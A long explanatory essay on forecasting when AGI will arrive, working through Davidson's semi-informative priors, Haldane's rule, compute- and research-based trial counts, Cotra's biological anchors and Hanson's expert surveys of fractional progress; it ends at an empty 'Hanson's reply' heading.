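People who are unsure about N can divide their confidence among several values. They then have to shift that confidence after each failure, because a failure is more likely under some values than others.

Davidson uses a button to show what goes wrong when someone doesn't update the weights they give to different hypotheses. Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button makes a sound on half of all presses, and a 50% chance that it never makes one. If he never changes these weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, so he puts the chance of three silent presses at 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. But he also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%. Because these beliefs contradict each other, he would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose him money. If he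 updates his weights after each silent press, the chance of three silent presses is 56% whichever way he calculates it.

The same reasoning applies to AI. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of 64 failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N + 63). That is 12% for 1/10, 61% for 1/100 and 94% for 1/1000. Somebody who gave these three values equal weight in 1956 should have changed the weights to 7%, 36% and 56% by 2020. They would then put the chance of success by 2036 at 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if they had kept the weights equal.

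Reweighting reduces the weight on the fastest priors the most. If the same person had started with equal weight on only Laplace's rule and 1/300, Laplace's rule would now have less than 2% of the weight. With 1/100 and 1/1000 instead, 64 failures move the weights only from 50–50 to 39–61. The record therefore rules out the idea that AGI was easy, but does little to show how hard it is.

### The chance that AGI is impossible

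The hypothesis that nobody can ever build AGI also gains weight with each failure, but far less against a slow prior than against Laplace's rule. Take someone who gave it 20% in 1956 and put the other 80% on a first-trial probability of 1/300. The 64 failures had a chance of 100% under the first hypothesis and 82% under the second. The weights become 0.2 and 0.8 × 0.82, which is 0.66, and after rescaling the chance that AGI is impossible is 0.2/0.86, or 23%. For other first-trial probabilities the results are:

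| First-trial probability, if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | The same with no weight on "impossible" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The third column rises and then falls. An optimist who started with a first-trial probability of 1/10 ends up with a lower forecast than someone who started at 1/100, because the failures surprise the optimist more and so give them more reason to conclude that AGI can't be built. With a 20% probability on impossibility, no first-trial probability gives a forecast above about 8%.

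Davidson thinks a jump from 20% to 67% is implausible, and he takes this as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20 and a weak reason to reject those above 1/100. He is choosing a first-trial probability because he finds the implications of the alternatives implausible, which may be hard to avoid when there is so little direct evidence for any particular value.

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a rule that gives much more weight to the possibility that something never happens. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that he was correcting a flaw in Laplace's rule as an account of how people learn general laws. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that a law holds without exception is zero, however many cases confirm it. After a hundred confirmations and no exceptions, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against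 the next thousand cases all confirming it. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that this was "at variance with all our notions".

Haldane's solution was to give half of the prior to the law being exactly true and half to Laplace's uniform prior. For AGI, the law would be "every year fails". After n failures the probability of the law is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 98.5% when n = 64. The chance of success in the next year is the remaining 1/(n + 2) multiplied by Laplace's 1/(n + 2). For the 16 years to 2036, it is

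1/66 × 16/81,

or 0.3%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

Most of the fall comes from the half of Haldane's prior that follows Laplace's rule, rather than the half on "never". Laplace's rule fits 64 failures so badly that almost any alternative would have fit them better. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version that allows exceptions to be rare from the start if the law is false. Its formula is the same as Davidson's with one virtual success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and half the prior still on "never", the 64 failures raise the probability of "never" from 50% to only 55%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.9%.

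A weight of one half also seems far too high for the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. Haldane's rule suits questions such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, where a law without exceptions is a natural hypothesis. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, and most experts regard AGI as feasible in principle. Davidson gives the impossibility hypothesis a weight of 10% in his main calculation.

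### Was there a first trial?

Nobody could have built AGI in 1956, because the work had to go through many stages and the later ones depended on the earlier ones. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is therefore not a believable estimate of the chance of success in the first year, and it is hard to say what else it could estimate. The framework makes this worse by treating the first year as the most promising, since the chance it assigns to success can only fall after that.

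Davidson has several replies to this objection, which he discusses at length in his answer to Hájek and Strasser. The simplest is to start counting later, once success had become conceivable. He also tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. To keep the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, two achievements must each have a 50% chance in that time, and so a first-trial probability of about 1/100 each. The chance of completing both in the first year is then 1 in 10,000, but the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%. With a hundred achievements it is 6.9%. It rises because the total for the century is fixed, so any probability removed from the early years moves to later ones.

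His most ambitious reply drops the idea of trials. He treats the formula as a curve that shows how likely AGI is to take any given number of years, and asks whether another reasonable curve would give a different answer. He thinks that a curve based on the same assumptions about AGI's difficulty, and about how estimates should change after failure, would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, but it seems enough to answer the complaint about the first trial, since 1/300 can then represent only a median wait of 299 years. The uncertainty about that median is also much larger than a factor of two.

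### Ignoring visible progress

The model with several achievements assumes that nobody knows how many of them are complete. If we do know, the forecast can change drastically. Suppose that two independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of work on both, and that Laplace's rule applies to each. Each has a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, so the chance of completing both is 4%. With three missing, the chance of completing all of them is 0.8%. These numbers are too low if the achievements are related, because success with one would then raise the probability of success with the others.

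Davidson deliberately left out what is known about how long hard projects take, and he lists this among the framework's weaknesses. The omission makes its short-range forecasts too high. In 2020 people could see that AI systems were nowhere near able to run a company or do scientific research, so AGI in 2021 was much less likely than the formula implied. To correct for this, if AGI can be ruled out for some future years, he counts those years as trials that have already failed. If AGI was certain not to arrive before the end of 2025, a first-trial probability of 1/300 makes the chance of AGI by 2036 2.9% instead of 4.2%.

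Progress can also be a reason to expect AGI sooner, but the framework cannot account for this when it uses yearly trials. Each year without AGI lowers the hazard rate, even if AI improved enormously during that year. Actual forecasters have instead come to expect AGI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though for a less demanding definition of AGI than most. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. These changes may be overreactions, but a person isolated since 1956 could not tell whether they were.

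Davidson answers that his forecast is a starting point, and that people should move away from it as far as their other evidence justifies. He says the framework isn't useful when people can reliably measure how far away a goal is and how fast they are approaching it, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. The disagreement is then about whether progress in AI can be measured this way.

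### How others rate the approach

Davidson published his report with outside reviews by Hájek and Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern, and replied to each. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with those that scatter them through the text. This is a fair worry about the full model, which also counts research and computing power as trials and averages the results using weights that Davidson set by intuition. That average gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The yearly version is easier to check because its result depends almost entirely on N.

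Another worry is that the same method could make anything look likely, even finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that alchemy would get an earlier start date, a much lower first-trial probability and far more weight on impossibility. This answers the objection, but it also shows how much the result depends on the user's judgement. The method may still be insensitive to smaller differences. If the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet, the same four reference classes would probably lead to the same 1/300.

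Sarma and colleagues are sceptical about forecasting AGI in general. They call the methods nascent, with limited track records, and they consider historical analogies "of limited value" because AGI has no precedent. Their chapter on methods concentrates on expert surveys, prediction markets, projections of computing power and trend extrapolation. If they are right about analogies, that counts heavily against the number 1/300, which rests only on such analogies. It is a weaker objection to using reference classes at all, because anyone who forecasts from the years of failure needs a first-trial probability, and people who don't use past projects to choose one usually end up with Laplace's 1/2.

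The RAND review also objects that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check its methods. Davidson proposed getting around this by collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and seeing how well his method would have predicted their arrival. He left that test to others.

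## Choosing what to count: years, researchers or computing power

The forecasts so far have treated each calendar year as one trial. That gives 1957, when few people worked on AI and their computers were extremely weak, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore also counted trials by the amount of AI research and by the computing power used to train the largest AI system. These are his chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020:

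| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low, central and high columns differ mainly in the first-trial probability. Every row uses the same history, but the central forecast nearly quadruples from the first row to the last.

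### Research effort

The simplest way to count research is to treat each year of one researcher's work as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, this puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 71%, compared with 20% when each calendar year is a trial. The estimate is higher because AI research has grown so fast that, on this count, more than twice as many trials fall between 2020 and 2036 as in the six decades of failure before.

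Davidson doesn't count this way, because later researchers usually find progress harder. He starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Then

dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects new research. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, which suggests that φ is below 1. If R is the total number of researcher-years so far, and the starting level of technology is small enough to ignore, the solution is

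A ∝ R^(1/(1 − φ)).

Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by the same percentage, however large R already is. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He concedes that this assumption is not trivial. It suits someone who doesn't know how much research AGI needs, even to within a factor of ten.

A field that grows at a steady percentage rate then has the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more. Davidson assumed that his first-trial probability of 1/300 per year fits a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11%, the growth in peer-reviewed papers over the previous twenty years. One year of AI research then counts as ln 1.11/ln 1.043, or about 2.5, ordinary years. The 64 failed years become 159 and the 16 years to 2036 become 40, so the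 chance of AGI by 2036 is

40/(299 + 159 + 40),

or 8%. Other measures of the field's growth range from 3% to 21% a year and give forecasts between 3% and 11%.

Growth matters here only because the prior is sceptical. Under the time-based rule the chance would be 40/(159 + 40), the same 20% as before, because faster growth multiplies past failures and future opportunities equally. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, most of the doubt comes from the 299 contributed by the prior, which doesn't grow.

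The calculation also assumes that AI research grew by 11% a year from the beginning, even during the slump after 1987. If research grew at the ordinary 4.3% until 2000 and by 11% after that, the record is equivalent to only 94 ordinary years and the forecast rises to 9%.

### Where the count begins

Starting the count in 2000 has a large effect only on the high estimates. In Davidson's high case for research, the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the field grows by 16% a year, so each year counts as about 3.5 trials. There were 226 failures from 1956 to 2020, and another 56 trials follow by 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 56/(99 + 226 + 56), or 15%. Counting from 2000 leaves only 71 failures, and the chance becomes 56/(99 + 71 + 56), or 25%. The low estimates hardly change when most of the failures are removed, because the failures had lowered them much less than they lowered the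 high one.

Very early start dates help the sceptic much less than they seem to. Davidson weighted years by technological progress, which he measured by the growth of French income per person. With those weights, the almost 7,000 years between 5000 BC and 1956 count as 139 trials. They count as 168 if the weights follow world population, and 220 if they follow economic growth.

With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, these extra failures lower the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 1.5% to 1.2% or 1.3%. They matter a lot only under Laplace's rule, where the forecast falls from 20% to between 5% and 7%. An early start date makes even less difference when trials are measured in research or computing power, because there were no AI researchers or digital computers before 1940.

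### The sum for computing power

For computing power, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop a single AI system. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Every 1% increase is the same fraction of an order of magnitude, so the time-based rule still works if T and t are measured in orders of magnitude instead of years.

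He began with the computation that $1 would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude. The largest training run at that time, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million, 6.7 orders of magnitude more than $1. The record therefore covers 17.7 orders of magnitude (11 + 6.7) without success.

For 2036, Davidson assumed that the price would fall by another two orders of magnitude. His cautious assumption was that the largest run would cost $100 million, which adds 1.3 orders for spending and makes 3.3 in total. His aggressive assumption was $100 billion, which makes 6.3. The chances of AGI by 2036 are

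3.3/(17.7 + 3.3) = 16% and 6.3/(17.7 + 6.3) = 26%.

The $1 starting point is arbitrary, but changing it doesn't affect the answer much. Starting from $1 million of computing in 1956 gives 22% and 35%, and starting from a single operation gives 12% and 21%. Counting percentage increases matters far more. If every operation counted as a trial instead, the chance of AGI would be 99.95% even under the cautious assumption, because the largest run in 2036 would contain about 2,200 times as many operations as GPT-3's.

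Like the time-based rule, these calculations are too optimistic about early success. Davidson's own figure of 15% averages over both spending assumptions and four ways of choosing a less optimistic prior. One of the four uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that period, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equally likely to produce AGI as five doublings of computing power. This gave 7% with cautious spending and 13% with aggressive spending. The other three methods gave higher figures, two of them because they start the count much later.

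### What happened to computing power

Davidson's assumptions for 2036 imply that the largest training run would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year in the cautious case and 2.5 in the aggressive one. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the training computation of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020.

Spending reached the level assumed in Davidson's cautious case more than a decade early. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data, shows the cost of the most expensive run rising about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023. If the rise was steady, the cost passed $100 million around the end of 2023. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 3.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. About 2.0 of these came from higher spending and 1.2 from cheaper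 computing. So by mid-2025 the computing power used in a single run had grown by almost all of the 3.3 orders of magnitude that Davidson's cautious case allowed by 2036.

No known training run has cost close to $100 billion. If training costs keep rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, the largest run would reach that cost in late 2029. Company budgets are already approaching that scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that covers much more than one training run.

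The rapid growth began around 2010. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* finds that the training computation of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since then, or 0.64 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the decade to 2020 accounts for about 6.4 of Davidson's 17.7 orders. The other 11.3 took the 54 years before 2010, at about 0.2 a year, so the rate roughly tripled. Counting years misses this change, because the period since 2010 contains less than a quarter of the years from 1956 to 2026 but nearly half of the orders of magnitude.

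The sum can now be done again from the end of 2026. Epoch AI's trend for the five largest models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, so the record is now about 21.7 orders of magnitude without AGI. The forecast depends on how long the growth lasts:

| Growth in computing power after 2026 | Further orders of magnitude by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fivefold a year throughout | 7.0 | 24% |
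| Fivefold a year until the end of 2030, then only from cheaper chips | 3.8 | 15% |
| Only from cheaper chips | 1.7 | 7% |

The first row is unrealistic. If costs kept rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, one training run in 2036 would cost several times the yearly output of the world economy. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, which makes the middle row the most reasonable. The 15% in that row is slightly below the 16% that the cautious assumption gave in 2020, even though computing power has grown much faster than that assumption allowed for. Somebody who had foreseen the growth in 2020 would have given AGI an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 31% chance by 2036. The first period has passed without AGI, and the extra failures recorded in it offset most of the effect of the extra growth still to come.

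With calendar years, the same rule's forecast for 2036 has fallen from 20% to 10/(70 + 10), or about 13%, simply because less time is left.

### A minimum amount of computing

Suppose that nobody can build AGI with less than a certain amount of computation, however good the algorithm. Then every attempt below that amount would have failed whether AGI is easy or extremely hard for people with enough computation, so those failures can't help us tell which is true. If such a threshold exists, the count should begin there.

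Davidson considered a threshold of this kind. He supposed that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. His colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate was that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would match what the brain can do. Two weeks is about 10⁶ seconds, so the threshold is about 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 was 2.5 orders of magnitude above that, so only 2.5 of the 17.7 orders of magnitude covered in 64 years count as failure.

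The time-based rule would then have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 57% or 72%, depending on spending. These figures aren't believable. With so short a record the forecast comes almost entirely from the prior, and the prior behind that rule makes early success far too likely. Davidson's alternative was to give AGI even odds by the time a training run used as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed during evolution, which he took to be 10⁴¹ FLOP. That is 20 orders of magnitude above the threshold, so the chances become

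3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3) = 13% and 6.3/(20 + 2.5 + 6.3) = 22%.

Repeating the calculation from the end of 2026, using the middle row of the table above, gives 3.8/(20 + 6.5 + 3.8), again about 13%. The threshold argument therefore removes most of the failures as a reason for doubt, but it doesn't by itself make AGI likely soon. Someone who accepts it still has to estimate how far above the threshold AGI might be.

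The failures are also mild evidence that there is a threshold. Another of Davidson's hypotheses has no threshold. It counts from 1956 and gives even odds of AGI by 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the computation in a human brain from birth to age 30. On that hypothesis, the chance of failing up to GPT-3 was about 51%. On the hypothesis with the threshold and evolution, it was 20/22.5, or 89%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two should have given the threshold hypothesis a probability of 64% by 2020.

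Davidson does not literally believe any of these biological hypotheses, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. The argument is also easy to abuse, because anyone can explain away the latest failure by placing the threshold just above the largest system so far, and can repeat this after each new failure. We should give a threshold much weight only if the evidence for it, such as measurements of the brain, is independent of the failures.

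### Whether ideas are the bottleneck

Computing power may also be the wrong thing to count. Perhaps the field lacks an idea that somebody could in principle have had in 1970 with pencil and paper. In that case the failures of the early decades do matter, because thousands of people looked for the idea and didn't find it. Research effort would then be the better measure, and Davidson's central forecast would be 8% instead of 15%.

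Grok 4 gives this view some support. Its developers trained it on more data than any earlier model. But evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Some people suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had. Those competitors were spending much of their computing power on experiments to find better training methods.

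But researchers may need a lot of computing power to see that an idea is good. Epoch AI, in a 2026 essay on AI software, describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation to match the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though that is very far beyond the range of the experiments. If the pattern holds, a researcher who had thought of the transformer when computers were much weaker might have seen only a modest improvement and given up. Some early failures to find the right idea would then have been due to a lack of computing power, which partly restores the threshold argument.

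The essay also suggests that most of the gain usually credited to algorithms may come from better training data. Neither the number of researchers nor the number of operations would be a good measure of improvements in data.

### How one input moved a forecast by decades

Forecasters can also use computing power to measure how far away advanced AI is. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI's guide to the framework describes computation as a key bottleneck in it. Cotra based her estimates of the requirement on several anchors, including the human brain and evolution. She then projected the price of computing, the willingness to spend on it, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the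 computation needed for a given result. This method does not use the years of failure. Her median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra's forecast had been close on spending and the price of computing, but far too low on algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. According to Epoch AI's data, the gain was about 200%, so the computation needed for a given result fell to a third each year.

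Cotra had relied mainly on the ImageNet study that Davidson also used. In that study, the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of almost 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system because researchers had worked directly on the narrow ImageNet test, and nobody could do the same for a system that didn't exist yet. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that matching the 2012 classifier was an easy one. Cotra had warned readers, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

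Multiplying growth in computing power by algorithmic progress gives growth in effective computation. Alexander reports that Cotra's inputs implied growth by a factor of 3.6 a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), while the actual figure was 10.7 (1.03 orders of magnitude). Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference in orders of magnitude. John Crox updated a later model by Davidson with Epoch AI's figures, which moved its date for AGI from the early 2040s to 2030.

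A simplified calculation shows why this input has so much effect. Alexander describes the distance to be crossed as about twelve orders of magnitude. Suppose that it was twelve in mid-2020 and that computing power grows fivefold every year:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3-fold | 14.8 | 2035 |
| 3-fold | 10.2 | 2030 |
| 10-fold | 7.1 | 2027 |
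| 50-fold | 5.0 | 2025 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the first row mainly because she expected computing power to grow more slowly, with growth in spending tapering off.

The correct row is still unknown. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists three estimates that imply gains of roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold between 2023 and 2025 for matching a level that an earlier model had reached. The 2026 Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The last row of the table can't be right as it stands, since 2025 has passed. Either the distance to AGI was more than twelve orders of magnitude, or gains that large on existing tests don't bring AGI closer at the same rate.

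Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one bad number spoiled it, but he allows that the anchors may have come out near a plausible value by luck. In *Open Thread 422*, he repeated a reason to suspect luck that one of his readers, David Schneider-Joseph, had given. Cotra had put the algorithms of 2020 at about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other human inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But even at Cotra's own slow rate, algorithms improve by 2.3 orders of magnitude in twenty years, so an estimate that ignores the date could easily be wrong by that much.

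Cotra also entered algorithmic progress as a single value rather than a range. The alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, later argued that this made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

The same correction has the opposite effect on Davidson's forecast. A threefold gain each year is about eleven doublings in seven years, instead of the 5.5 he took from ImageNet. One doubling of research would then be equivalent to about eleven doublings of computing power, so each increase in computing power would be less likely to produce AGI. With ten doublings, the closest case he calculated, his probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 7% to 4% with cautious spending and from 13% to 8% with aggressive spending. In Cotra's model, better algorithms reduce the computing power still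 needed for AGI, but in this part of Davidson's they only reduce how much past progress is attributed to computing power.

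## Extrapolating the rate of past progress

Davidson's framework does not account for how good AI has become. Robin Hanson, who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, instead starts with how much of the distance to human ability AI has covered and how long that took.

### Five percent in twenty years

Hanson described the method in *AI Progress Estimate* after attending a 2012 conference on probability in AI, his old subject. He guessed that the subject had come 5–10% of the way to human ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others there who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. He kept asking experts he met at workshops and talks the same question until 2017.

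The forecast divides the years elapsed by the fraction of the distance covered. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, then at that rate the whole distance takes 20/0.05, or 400 years, of which 380 remain. If it has covered 10%, the total is 200 years.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the answers. These are representative, with the wait they imply counted from 2020:

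| Subfield | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | None |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 73 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 172 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 372 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 376 |
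| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,970 |
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,970 |

Researchers usually give much earlier dates when asked directly when human-level AI will arrive, typically 40 or 50 years away. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained why he trusts their answers about past progress more. He said people think about distant, abstract things through simple theories that leave out the messy details, while somebody who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years remembers what didn't work. He also noted that researchers give dates about twice as far off when asked when most people will lose their jobs, though the two events should come close together.

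He asks about each subfield as people conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise experts could look back and report only on the areas where AI had done well.

His method also makes early success much less likely than a constant hazard rate does. If AGI could arrive in a single leap and the average wait were 200 years, the chance of it arriving would be one in 200 every year. Hanson thinks that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, so the total time should vary much less. On this view, a field that has covered 5% of the distance has almost no chance of finishing within a couple of decades.

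The answers are rough, though. Francesca Rossi said in 2015 that constraint reasoning had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. Faltings and Henry Kautz said that constraint satisfaction, which is nearly the same subject, had reached human level twenty years earlier. The three must have had different goals in mind. When the percentages are small, slight differences between them also change the forecast a lot. An answer of 4% instead of 5% adds a century.

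### Centuries or decades

AI Impacts applied the same division to a larger group, the machine-learning researchers who took its 2016 survey. They named the area they had worked in longest. They then said what fraction of the distance to human ability it had covered since they started. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) gives these results:

| Respondents | Number | Median years left from 2020 |
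| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

These figures assume that each subfield keeps progressing at its average past rate, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson thinks it would take longer, because AI would probably need human ability in most subfields.

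The estimate of 372 years is less precise than it looks. It comes from the median answer, Mitchell's 5%, given in 2012. At 5% in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years, minus the 20 already past and the eight from 2012 to 2020.

Experience explains part of the gap between the two surveys. Hanson asked only people with twenty years in a field, and the eight such people in the 2016 survey also gave a long forecast. Newcomers may give shorter forecasts because they overrate the progress they have seen. Or most of the progress may have been recent, in which case both groups could be reporting accurately. Suppose a field advanced one unit a year for fifteen years, then five units a year for five years, and has 100 units left. Someone who has worked in it for all twenty years has seen 40 units of progress, or two a year, and expects the rest to take 50 years. Someone who arrived five years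 ago has seen five units a year and expects it to take 20.

Recent progress probably can't explain the whole difference. The medians, counted from 2016, when the researchers answered, are 146 years for the veterans and 28 for the newcomers, a ratio of about five. If both groups' reports were accurate, nearly all of the progress in twenty years must have come in the last four. That may be close to the truth for image recognition, but it is hard to believe of every subfield. The ratio is also very uncertain because there were only eight veterans.

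One more result suggests that respondents didn't think very hard. The whole field should take at least as long as any of its parts, but those who answered for machine learning as a whole gave a median of 32 years, while those who answered for a narrow subfield gave 44.

### What a little acceleration does

In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. Four of the nine experts who answered Hanson on this point said the same. Everyone he asked in 2012 reported no acceleration, and all four reports of it came between 2014 and 2016. Three of these four experts said the speed-up had begun within the last five years. Hanson nevertheless wrote in 2015 that his respondents typically saw no acceleration.

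Acceleration matters enormously over such long periods. Take a subfield that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years:

| Speed of progress | Progress in the second decade, relative to the first | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 1.0 times | 380 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 1.4 times | 68 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 2.0 times | 39 |

An expert could easily fail to notice that the second decade brought 1.4 times as much progress as the first. The answer "5%, with no noticeable acceleration", based on impressions from twenty years, is therefore compatible with a wait of 380 years if progress is steady and 68 years if it keeps accelerating at that rate. The shorter figure isn't a better forecast by default, because the acceleration may stop.

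### A reductio from computing power

In an essay based on interviews with Carl Shulman, Mark Xu asked what would happen if past trends continued for another 372 years. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year, the money available for the largest training run would rise by a factor of more than 10⁵. If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar would buy 10⁴⁸ times as much computation. Together, these trends would increase the computation used in the largest training run by a factor of about 10⁵³, from the roughly 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3 to about 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

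Hanson's extrapolation therefore implies that human-level AI will take about 10³⁵ times the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Davidson assumed for the whole of evolution. Xu and Shulman knew that this much growth is physically impossible. They pointed out that experts saw 5% progress during two decades in which the price of computing fell several hundredfold. Expecting the same progress in each future period assumes that computing will grow as much each time.

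The eight veterans' figure of 142 years implies a training run of about 10⁴³ FLOP, which is less implausible but still a hundred times the estimate for evolution. The same calculation for the 36-year forecast gives about 10²⁸ FLOP. That is only about ten times the largest runs of 2026, because spending on training has grown much faster than the economy.

Xu and Shulman concluded that experts' sense of progress must lag behind the inputs. They illustrated this with savings. One dollar that grows by 10% a year takes about 217 years to become $1 billion, and only 24 more to become $10 billion. After 217 years, an investor who measures progress in dollars will conclude that the money is 10% of the way to $10 billion and that the whole process will take 217/0.1, or about 2,170 years, which is nine times too long. A better measure is the logarithm, which counts factors of ten. The money has grown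 by nine of the ten factors of ten it needs, so it is 90% of the way, and 217/0.9 gives the right answer of about 241 years.

Nobody knows which kind of scale AI researchers have in mind when they say 5%, and the researchers may not know themselves. Some natural scales are already logarithmic. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess as an example of exponential improvements in an input producing only linear improvements in performance. Chess ratings rise by roughly the same number of points each time a program's computing power doubles. A researcher who measured chess progress by ratings would be right to divide, as long as computing power kept doubling.

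Hanson's figure therefore has a problem on either kind of scale. If the experts judged progress as an investor counts dollars, dividing was a mistake. If they judged it as players count rating points, dividing was correct, but the answer then requires the 10⁵³. One could reply that computing power doesn't drive progress, for example because the field lacks ideas, but that is hard to reconcile with Hanson's own claim that slower gains in hardware should slow down software too.

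Xu and Shulman think experts' judgements resemble the dollar scale, on which most of the visible progress comes at the end. Human brains are less than ten times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities had come 90% of the way to a human's.

### Hanson's reply

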